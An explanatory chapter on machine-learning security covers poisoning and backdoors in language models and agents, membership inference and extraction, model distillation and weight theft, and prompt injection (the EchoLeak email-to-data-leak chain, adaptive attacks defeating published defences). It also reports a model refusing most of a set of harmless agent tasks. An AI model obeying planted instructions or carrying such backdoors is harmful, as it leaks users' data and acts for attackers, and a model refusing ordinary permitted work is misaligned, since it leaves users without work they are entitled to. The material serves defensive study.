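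An attacker needs less corrupted data to cause errors on chosen inputs than to make a model inaccurate overall. To get a loan for his cousin, a clerk with access to a lender's training data can invent borrowers with her income, debts and years in the job, all marked "repaid". Few real borrowers resemble her, so a small number of invented records can outweigh theirs.

To plant a backdoor, the clerk chooses a trigger that honest records never contain. Suppose the application form asks for the employer's name. The clerk makes up a company and adds 200 fake records of borrowers with poor finances who work there and always repay. Since no honest record mentions the company, nothing in the data contradicts the pattern that its employees repay. Anyone who later names it on the form gets a loan.

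### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

The lender tests its model on records that it kept out of training. If those records are all genuine, none of them names the invented company, and the model does as well as it would have done without the backdoor. If the lender set aside a random tenth of the clerk's file, the test includes about 20 of the 200 false records. These records are labeled "repaid" and the model predicts "repaid", so the lender counts those predictions as correct. A tester who suspected a backdoor would still have to guess the company's name.

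Standard tests of language models can also miss poisoning. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned 12 openly available language models and compared them with the originals on three common benchmarks. The poisoned models retained their general ability.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest poisoning experiment. Earlier work had assumed that an adversary needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents might be enough.

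They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random places. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

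The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test whether the attack worked, Souly and colleagues gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the replies, a score that is high for text that looks random. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

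With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while replies without the trigger stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Models of all sizes also tended to acquire the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

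Souly and colleagues also taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned samples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. The same was true in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned samples gave a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset held 1,000 samples or 100,000. A backdoored version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of the clean version on each of eight benchmarks.

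The study has important limits, most of which it acknowledges. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and gibberish and German are easy to teach. Anthropic's summary of the work says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier research found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

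The main experiments also left out the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues trained the English-to-German models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost vanished from the 6.9-billion-parameter model and became much weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this training targeted the behaviour they had planted, which a real developer would not usually know.

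### Why a constant number is worse than a constant percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If an adversary really needed 0.1 per cent of the training text, the number of documents of that length would grow with the model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1 per cent | Documents that sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 |
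| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 250 |

A developer could make poisoning harder just by collecting more text if the adversary had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. But if 250 documents are enough regardless of the dataset's size, more text gives no such protection. It may even help the adversary, because collecting from more websites gives outsiders more places to put those documents.

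Filters also have to be much better. Suppose a filter removes 99 per cent of poisoned documents. An adversary who needs 250 to get through must plant 25,000, which is laborious but possible with automated tools. If the largest model in the table needed 154,800, the adversary would have to plant over 15 million to get past the same filter.

Anthropic argues that publishing the result still helps defenders more than attackers, because the adversary has to choose the poisoned data first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. It adds that attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any material into a training set, since someone with one guaranteed page could always have made it longer. The point about access is fair, but the argument leaves developers responsible for doing the inspection.

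### Follow-up work in 2026

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often outsiders' website comments would reach a training set. The study sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the filters of one open dataset. An attempt to plant a comment on a random page would therefore have about a 0.13 per cent chance (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) of reaching that dataset, and an adversary would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. Text in advertisements never got through, because Common Crawl does not capture it.

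This estimate is based on a single set of filters. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, some of which would block automated comments. Some people are already trying to spoil training data, including artists who alter their own pictures. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines public tools such as Poison Fountain, which serve corrupted text to the programs that collect web pages. In 11 online threads about the tools, people claimed that the text gets past developers' filters, while in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

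Whether a planted behaviour survives later training seems to depend on the behaviour and how the adversary teaches it. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over a competitor, using 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the planted brand in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After the model was trained as an assistant on clean data, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to under three. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

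Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got the opposite result with a more dangerous behaviour. They built agents (language models that use tools to take actions) that work by typing commands on a computer. The poison taught the agents to download and run an adversary's program when they encountered a trigger. It again made up 0.1 per cent of the text, and all the later training was clean. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name in the user's request, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of requests. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so for 13.1 per cent. A string of rare characters was a much less effective trigger, reaching only 10.5 per cent in the largest agent. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent on benchmarks and a clean one scored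 58.3, so the scores again did not reveal the poisoning.

Hu and colleagues did not test whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as the dataset grows, because all their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Their main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-character trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests. An adversary who wants a backdoor that does real harm and survives later training may therefore need far more than 250 documents. It is not yet known how many more, or whether the number grows with the dataset.

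### Hashes, filters and inspection

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. If the maintainers of a picture dataset publish a hash with each web address, users can discard every picture that no longer matches, which stops the expired-domain attack completely. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now publish hashes, though three that appeared after their first warning did not. Most changes are innocent, however, so users also discard many harmless pictures. In one dataset of 3.3 million pictures from 2018, 2.9 million were still online five years later but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, mainly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. The defence for Wikipedia is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors. Volunteers would then catch about 90 per cent of vandalism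 before release, compared with 50 per cent if the delay were five minutes.

No trusted original exists for the web as a whole, so developers rely on filters. Most filters screen for badly written or repetitive pages, but poisoned text can be well written and varied. Hu and colleagues had more success poisoning models with ordinary prose that stated the rule linking trigger and command than with sample conversations that demonstrated it, and the prose is also harder to filter. Some developers have language models rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. They suggest that developers strip out comments, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

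After training, a developer can inspect the model for backdoors. One method searches for a short string that changes the model's behaviour on many different inputs, much as an attacker searches for an adversarial example. Other methods train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, or remove suspicious parts of the network and retrain the rest on clean data. Souly and colleagues, reviewing such methods, note that retraining can be ineffective for large models. Searching is easier if the inspector knows what the planted behaviour looks like. A trigger that is an ordinary folder name is also much harder to notice than a string of nonsense.

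### Voting among many models

Certified voting comes with a proof. The lender assigns each record to one of 1,000 slices, using a fixed rule that depends only on the record itself, and trains a separate model on each slice. Every model then votes on each application.

Suppose 700 models vote to refuse an applicant, 200 to approve her and 100 to refer her to a loan officer. Each false record that the clerk adds goes into one slice, so it can change at most one model. The worst it can do is turn a "refuse" into an "approve", which narrows the gap of 500 votes by two. After 249 such changes the vote is 451 to 449 and the refusal stands. It takes 250 to produce a tie. The lender sees the vote only after any poisoning has happened, but the same arithmetic works backwards. If fewer than 250 of its records are false additions, a vote of 700 to 200 means that the models would have refused her without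 them too. (The match with the 250 documents in the language-model study is a coincidence.)

The proof holds however cleverly the clerk chooses the records, but it covers each decision separately. A vote of 480 to 460 is safe against only nine false records. Editing an existing record may move it to another slice and so affect two models, which halves the protection. The main drawback is lower accuracy, because a lender with 200,000 records would train each model on just 200. For large language models, training 1,000 separate copies is impractical. And if all 1,000 models start from the same downloaded model, a backdoor in that model can affect them all, and the proof no longer applies.

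### Control over the supply chain

Tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor, and later training may not remove it, so a developer also has to control what goes into the model. Hu and colleagues conclude that the origin of the training text should count as part of an agent's security, along with its later training and deployment.

In practice, this means keeping provenance records that show where each dataset and pre-trained model came from, who could have changed it, and its hash on arrival. If one source turns out to be bad, the developer can then find every model that used it and retrain without it. A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since it was hashed, so the developer also needs a reason to trust the original contents. For example, a lender that buys repayment records could check them against actual bank payments. This would expose the clerk's 200 invented borrowers,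 which counted in the model's favour in the accuracy test.

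## Extracting training data and copying models

An adversary can also extract information from a model without changing how it works. The lender's credit scores would stay just as accurate, so its accuracy tests would not reveal the extraction.

### Membership inference

Training lowers a model's loss on the records in its training data, so the model usually fits those records a little better than others. Suppose a borrower with a low income and large debts repaid her loan in full. A credit model trained without her record might put her probability of default at 0.6, and one trained with it at 0.4. An outsider who knows her details can enter them, read the estimate and guess whether her record was in the training data. This is called membership inference, and it harms the person the record describes. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where knowing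 that someone took part reveals the diagnosis.

The simplest membership inference attack calculates the model's loss on a record and labels the record a member of the training data if the loss is below a fixed threshold. This works poorly because some people are easier to predict than others. A well-paid borrower with no debts who repaid has a low loss whether or not she was in the training data, while an unusual borrower has a fairly high loss even if she was in it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that attacks of this kind cannot reliably separate easy-to-predict non-members from hard-to-predict members.

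A better attack sets a separate standard for each person. The adversary trains "shadow models" on similar data, some with that person's record and some without, and notes the scores each group returns for that person. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. It fits a bell curve to each group's scores and compares how likely the lender's actual answer is under each curve. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the state of the art for an adversary who can train enough shadow models.

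Carlini, Chien and colleagues also changed how researchers measure success. Earlier papers reported average accuracy, which can mislead. Suppose an outsider tests 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 borrowed from the lender, with one of two attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of borrowers flagged | 60% | 5% |
| Share of non-borrowers flagged (false-positive rate) | 40% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy over the two groups | 60% | 52% |
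| People flagged | 600 borrowers, 3,600 others | 50 borrowers, 9 others |
| Chance that a flagged person borrowed | 14% | 85% |

Attack B is barely better than a coin toss on average, but it exposes 50 people with confidence, while Attack A exposes nobody in particular. Carlini and colleagues therefore propose judging attacks by how many members they find at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent or less. Most earlier attacks did badly on this measure, and LiRA was ten times as powerful. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports raising the share of members found at low false-positive rates by over 25 per cent compared with strong existing attacks.

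Shadow models are impractical for large language models, since few people can afford to train even one. Outsiders also cannot measure the false-positive rate, because they would need texts that resemble the training data but that the developer left out, and they do not know how the developer chose the training data. For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that membership inference attacks usually cannot show that a company used a particular text. Getting the model to reproduce the text is much stronger evidence.

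### Recovering text from language models

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. If a passage appeared often in training, the most likely continuation of its opening may be the rest of the passage, word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and they use "extraction" to mean recovering the passage from the model. In the standard test, they give the model 50 tokens of a known training text and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

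In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered 604 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries.

Attackers can also extract nearly entire books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, counting only long passages that matched a book almost word for word. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a jailbreak, while Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request.

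These are the study's most striking results. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. They used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. All four models are now old, although the method still worked on some of the systems three months after the researchers warned the companies.

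The figures for books probably overstate the risk to any one person's data, because a famous novel is copied all over the web, while a private letter may appear there only once. But a harmful leak can be far shorter than a book, such as a single line with a name and a diagnosis.

Extraction harms the people named in the text and its authors. It can also create legal trouble for the developer. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, then under appeal, that a memorised work inside a model can itself be an infringing copy.

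### Differential privacy

Refusals and output filters try to stop a model from repeating what it has memorised. Differential privacy instead limits how much the model can reveal about any one record, with a mathematical guarantee. Take two training files, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a certain borrower's record and the other does not. Training must involve some randomness, and for every set S of models that it might produce,

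P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Here ε is the "privacy budget", not the limit on changes to an image. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The other number, δ, allows for a small probability that information leaks anyway.

Suppose ε is 1 and δ is 0, and an adversary thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the lender used the borrower's record, which is odds of 1 to 1. Any model the adversary then examines was at most e, or about 2.72, times as likely to result from training with her record as without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, so they rise to at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73 per cent. An adversary who started at 1 per cent could reach at most about 2.7 per cent.

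The guarantee also caps the measure Carlini and colleagues recommend. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, no attack can identify more than 0.27 per cent of the members, even if the adversary has all the model's parameters and knows every other record in the dataset.

The usual method for differentially private training computes each record's adjustment to the model, caps its size and adds random noise to the total. The cap limits how far an unusual borrower's record can move the model, and the noise hides any remaining influence. Both make the model less accurate. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 81.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8 and no extra data, compared with about 95 per cent for ordinary training. Even an ε of 8 is a loose guarantee in theory, since it would allow an adversary's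 confidence that a record was in the training data to rise from 50 to 99.97 per cent.

Organisations often choose large privacy budgets to keep their data useful. Vassilev and colleagues mention that the 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 330 million. The real leakage is probably much smaller, because the formula assumes the worst case. Auditors can estimate it by planting invented records in the training data and checking whether an attack finds them. This gives only a minimum, since a better attack might find more.

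The guarantee also covers single records rather than people. If the same borrower has five records in the file, an ε of 1 becomes an ε of 5 for her, and the 73 per cent becomes 99.3 per cent. A phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages likewise gets little protection. Differential privacy does not stop anyone from copying the lender's formula, because it protects the data and not the model.

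### Solving a simple model from its answers

A rival who wants the lender's formula may be able to calculate it. Suppose the credit model is a logistic regression, which is a linear model whose score s the logistic function converts into a probability p. The conversion is easy to reverse:

s = ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The rival has d + 1 unknowns to find: the weights of the d inputs and the constant b. Each query with an exact reply gives one equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough, or 21 applications for a model with twenty inputs. When every box contains zero, s equals b, so a reply of 0.27 means that b is about −1. If one missed payment then raises the reply to 0.5, s is 0 and the weight on missed payments is about 1. Each remaining weight takes one more query. If the website rejects zeros, the rival can use other values and solve the equations together,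 as long as no equation follows from the others.

Returning only "yes" or "no" makes copying the model slower. The rival has to find applications on the border between approval and refusal, for instance by repeatedly halving the gap between one that passes and one that fails. Ten halvings locate a border point to within a thousandth of the original gap, and twenty points determine the border for a model with twenty inputs. This takes about 200 queries instead of 21, and the resulting copy shows who would be refused but not the probabilities.

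The lender is the main victim, because a competitor gets the lender's work without paying for it. A dishonest applicant could also use the copy to plan a white-box attack.

### Copying large models through their interface

No such shortcut works for large neural networks in general. Vassilev and colleagues report that even building a different model that behaves identically is computationally prohibitive. An adversary can still build an approximate copy by distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed.

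Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* notes that Google and OpenAI made similar accusations that month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger numbers.

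| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |

These are Anthropic's own counts. It traced the campaigns through network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it is a competitor and uses the same findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Three US agencies jointly warned about the practice on 8 September. China called the claims "unfounded accusations", according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

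The counts also don't measure how much the copiers gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats this as the core question. Anthropic says that in its own research, distilling from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected brought significant gains.

Copying a model directly harms the company that paid to develop it. Critics answer that the American laboratories also trained on other people's work, an objection Martindale (2026) discusses in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Anthropic, for example, agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors (Lichtenberg, 2026).

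Copying a model can also harm people other than its developer. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. Some of Moonshot's customers thereby exposed internal code and working passwords to Anthropic without knowing it was involved. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues that the public is also at risk, because a student model can learn its teacher's skills, for example in hacking, without its safeguards. The argument suits OpenAI commercially, but it is plausible because developers have to train models separately to refuse dangerous requests.

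### Query limits and coarser answers

A limit on queries per account works only if an adversary has few accounts. Lawfare reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical prompts. Looking for these patterns fails when a company buys logs of other people's conversations from resellers, because the company sends no queries itself.

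The other defence is to reveal less in each answer, as when the lender replies "yes" or "no" instead of 0.27. For language models, the most valuable output is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, since it shows the student how to reach that answer. Developers now hide or summarise this reasoning, and copiers try to recover it. OpenAI tested its protection with an automated adaptive attack, which recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

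Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Its filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Both companies were testing their own defences, and Anthropic can count only the copying it detects. Copiers can also still train on final answers. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue to protect its models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

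Coarser answers give only limited protection to the people in the training data. Hiding the probability makes membership inference harder, but some attacks need only "yes" or "no" answers.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who breaks into the developer's computers can take the model's parameters, usually called the weights. The copy is exact, and query limits do nothing to prevent the theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, define five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, which are mostly state agencies, and level 5 is meant to withstand their top-priority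 operations.

The theft of a model's weights most obviously harms its owner, but it also lets the thief run membership inference and extraction attacks for as long as they like, without any filters. The privacy of the people in the training data then depends on what the model memorised. If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, the 73 per cent limit still applies after the theft.

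## Language models and agents: jailbreaks and planted instructions

An adversary can often make a language model leak data or misbehave just by writing text that it reads. When a loan officer asks the lender's language model to summarise an applicant's letter, the software combines the lender's standing instructions, the officer's request and the letter into a single text called the prompt. The model may follow an instruction in the letter, because nothing in its computation ensures that it obeys only certain parts of the prompt. The lender can put labels around the letter, but the labels are also text, and the applicant can write something that contradicts them.

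Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never runs the contents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C explains why language models have no equivalent. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token.

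### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an attack by the user against the developer, while a prompt injection is an attack by a third party against the user. For example, an applicant might write a letter instructing the officer's assistant to describe her debts as small, or a job seeker might hide a request for an interview in a CV. Many security companies call both attacks prompt injection, distinguishing "direct" injection, which the user types, from "indirect" injection, which somebody plants in material the model reads.

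Jailbreaks and injections call for different defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that jailbreaks are usually attempts to get content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular users, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files. A developer can list forbidden content and check every answer for it. But an injected instruction may be to do something ordinary, such as sending an email, which is wrong only because the attacker had no right to request it. A defence against injection therefore has to take account of where an instruction came from.

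Injection is more dangerous when the model is part of an agent, because the planted instructions can make it send messages, move files or run programs, whereas a chatbot can only produce misleading text.

### EchoLeak: from an email to leaked files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found an attack, which they named EchoLeak, that could make Copilot leak those files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it in *EchoLeak* as the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use.

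The adversary in this attack cannot query Copilot, which serves only the company's staff. They send one employee an email that reads like a normal business message but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot searches for relevant material and adds it to the prompt, which can bring in the adversary's email along with internal documents. Copilot then follows the planted instructions and includes in its answer a web address containing the most sensitive details it has found. The address is presented as the location of an image, so the employee's software requests it automatically when displaying the answer. That request sends the details to the adversary's server without the employee clicking on anything.

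Microsoft already had a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a rule that allowed images only from approved addresses. The researchers found a way past all three defences. They reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public in June. Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

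The leak needed untrusted input (the email), private data (the company's files) and a way out (the image request). Removing any one would have prevented it. If Copilot had ignored mail from outside the company, it would never have received the instructions. If it had been unable to open internal files while handling outside mail, it would have had nothing secret to put in the address. If the software had blocked every outside address, the details would have stayed on the employee's screen.

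Each of these restrictions makes the assistant less useful, because employees want answers that draw on customers' emails, combine them with internal documents and include links. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that keeping outside text separate may cause the assistant to ignore relevant information. Protecting private data and blocking the ways it could be sent out also do not stop a letter meant only to distort a summary. An applicant who wants her debts to look small needs only the assistant to read her letter and the loan officer to trust the summary.

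### Training models to rank their sources

Developers train models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and to treat text from documents and web pages only as information. The training data include planted instructions, which the model learns to ignore.

This defence adds no extra step to each answer, and it works well against familiar attacks. In the reported tests of Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, planted instructions succeeded only 2 per cent of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Nasr and colleagues then designed attacks specifically for Meta SecAlign and succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Most of their attacks on models trained this way imitated a higher-ranked source. Ranking sources helps only if the model can tell them apart, and it has to do so from text that the adversary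 partly wrote.

More training examples do not necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. Mądry and colleagues had a similar problem with image networks trained on one-step attacks.

A model that has learned to watch for attacks may also refuse ordinary work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the 97 harmless tasks in their version of AgentDojo, with no planted instructions, and recorded refusals on 52 of them. They suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, in which case it would refuse less often in everyday use. They also report that the model completed 69.1 per cent of the same tasks in one set-up, so at least some of the refusals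 must come from other set-ups, which makes the count hard to interpret.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A developer can also use a separate model, called a classifier, to check a language model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's main defence of this kind, which is aimed at jailbreaks. The developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, use it to generate many artificial examples, and train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

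The original system refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and increased computing costs by 23 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this system. Reconstruction attacks scatter a forbidden request through harmless text so that the input classifier doesn't detect it. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer, which can evade a classifier that checks the answer without the request. Both kinds of attack can also make the model's answers worse. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other.

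Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. To reduce computation, they then added a lightweight first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already computes internally as it writes. The probe therefore adds almost no computation.

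To compare the versions, testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
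|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a linear probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version needs far less computation and refuses about one ordinary request in 2,000. The evidence that it resists attacks better than the earlier two-stage version is weaker. Testers found one flaw in 198,000 queries, when the earlier version's rate would have produced about 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack that worked on all eight questions. The programme's testers had not found one for the two-stage version either, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

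These classifiers look for a narrow range of content that few customers ask about. Planted instructions are harder to detect because they can resemble ordinary business messages, as the EchoLeak email did. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors and got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent. Many of the texts that got through contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine documents. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

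### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, including Meta SecAlign and the four detectors. Some target jailbreaks and others prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, and none of the twelve proved robust.

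Two of the simplest defences are marking the untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it. Attacks from AgentDojo's fixed set succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent takes any of the same actions. Attacks designed without MELON in mind got past it 76 per cent of the time, and attacks designed with full knowledge of it got past it 95 per cent of the time.

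The automated attacks proposed a text, scored the result and revised the text. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of test cases, automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the participants between them succeeded in all. With image models, by contrast, a standard program is usually better than a person at finding altered inputs. A developer testing a language-model defence still needs skilled people as well as automated attacks.

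The attackers could use a lot of computing power, and in the automated tests of detectors they saw the detector's confidence score for each attempt. Someone attacking a stranger's AI assistant by email would get much less feedback. The results show that these defences can fail badly, but not how often they would fail against an ordinary criminal. Several of the researchers had helped develop CaMeL, a different kind of defence that was not among the twelve tested.

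### Keeping planted text from choosing actions

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, a defence that does not depend on the model recognising a planted instruction. Suppose a loan officer tells an agent to summarise an applicant's letter and send the summary to her colleague Julie. CaMeL gives this request to a planning model, which never sees the letter. The planning model writes a short program to fetch the letter, have it summarised, and send the summary to Julie. A second, quarantined model reads the letter and writes the summary, but it has no tools. If the letter contains an instruction to email the applicant's file to somebody else, the quarantined model may be misled, but it cannot send anything, and the program contains no step for emailing the file.

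The letter can still make the summary false. If the officer's request included a choice, the letter can also influence which planned step the program takes. To limit the damage, CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and can check it against security policies before using a tool. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

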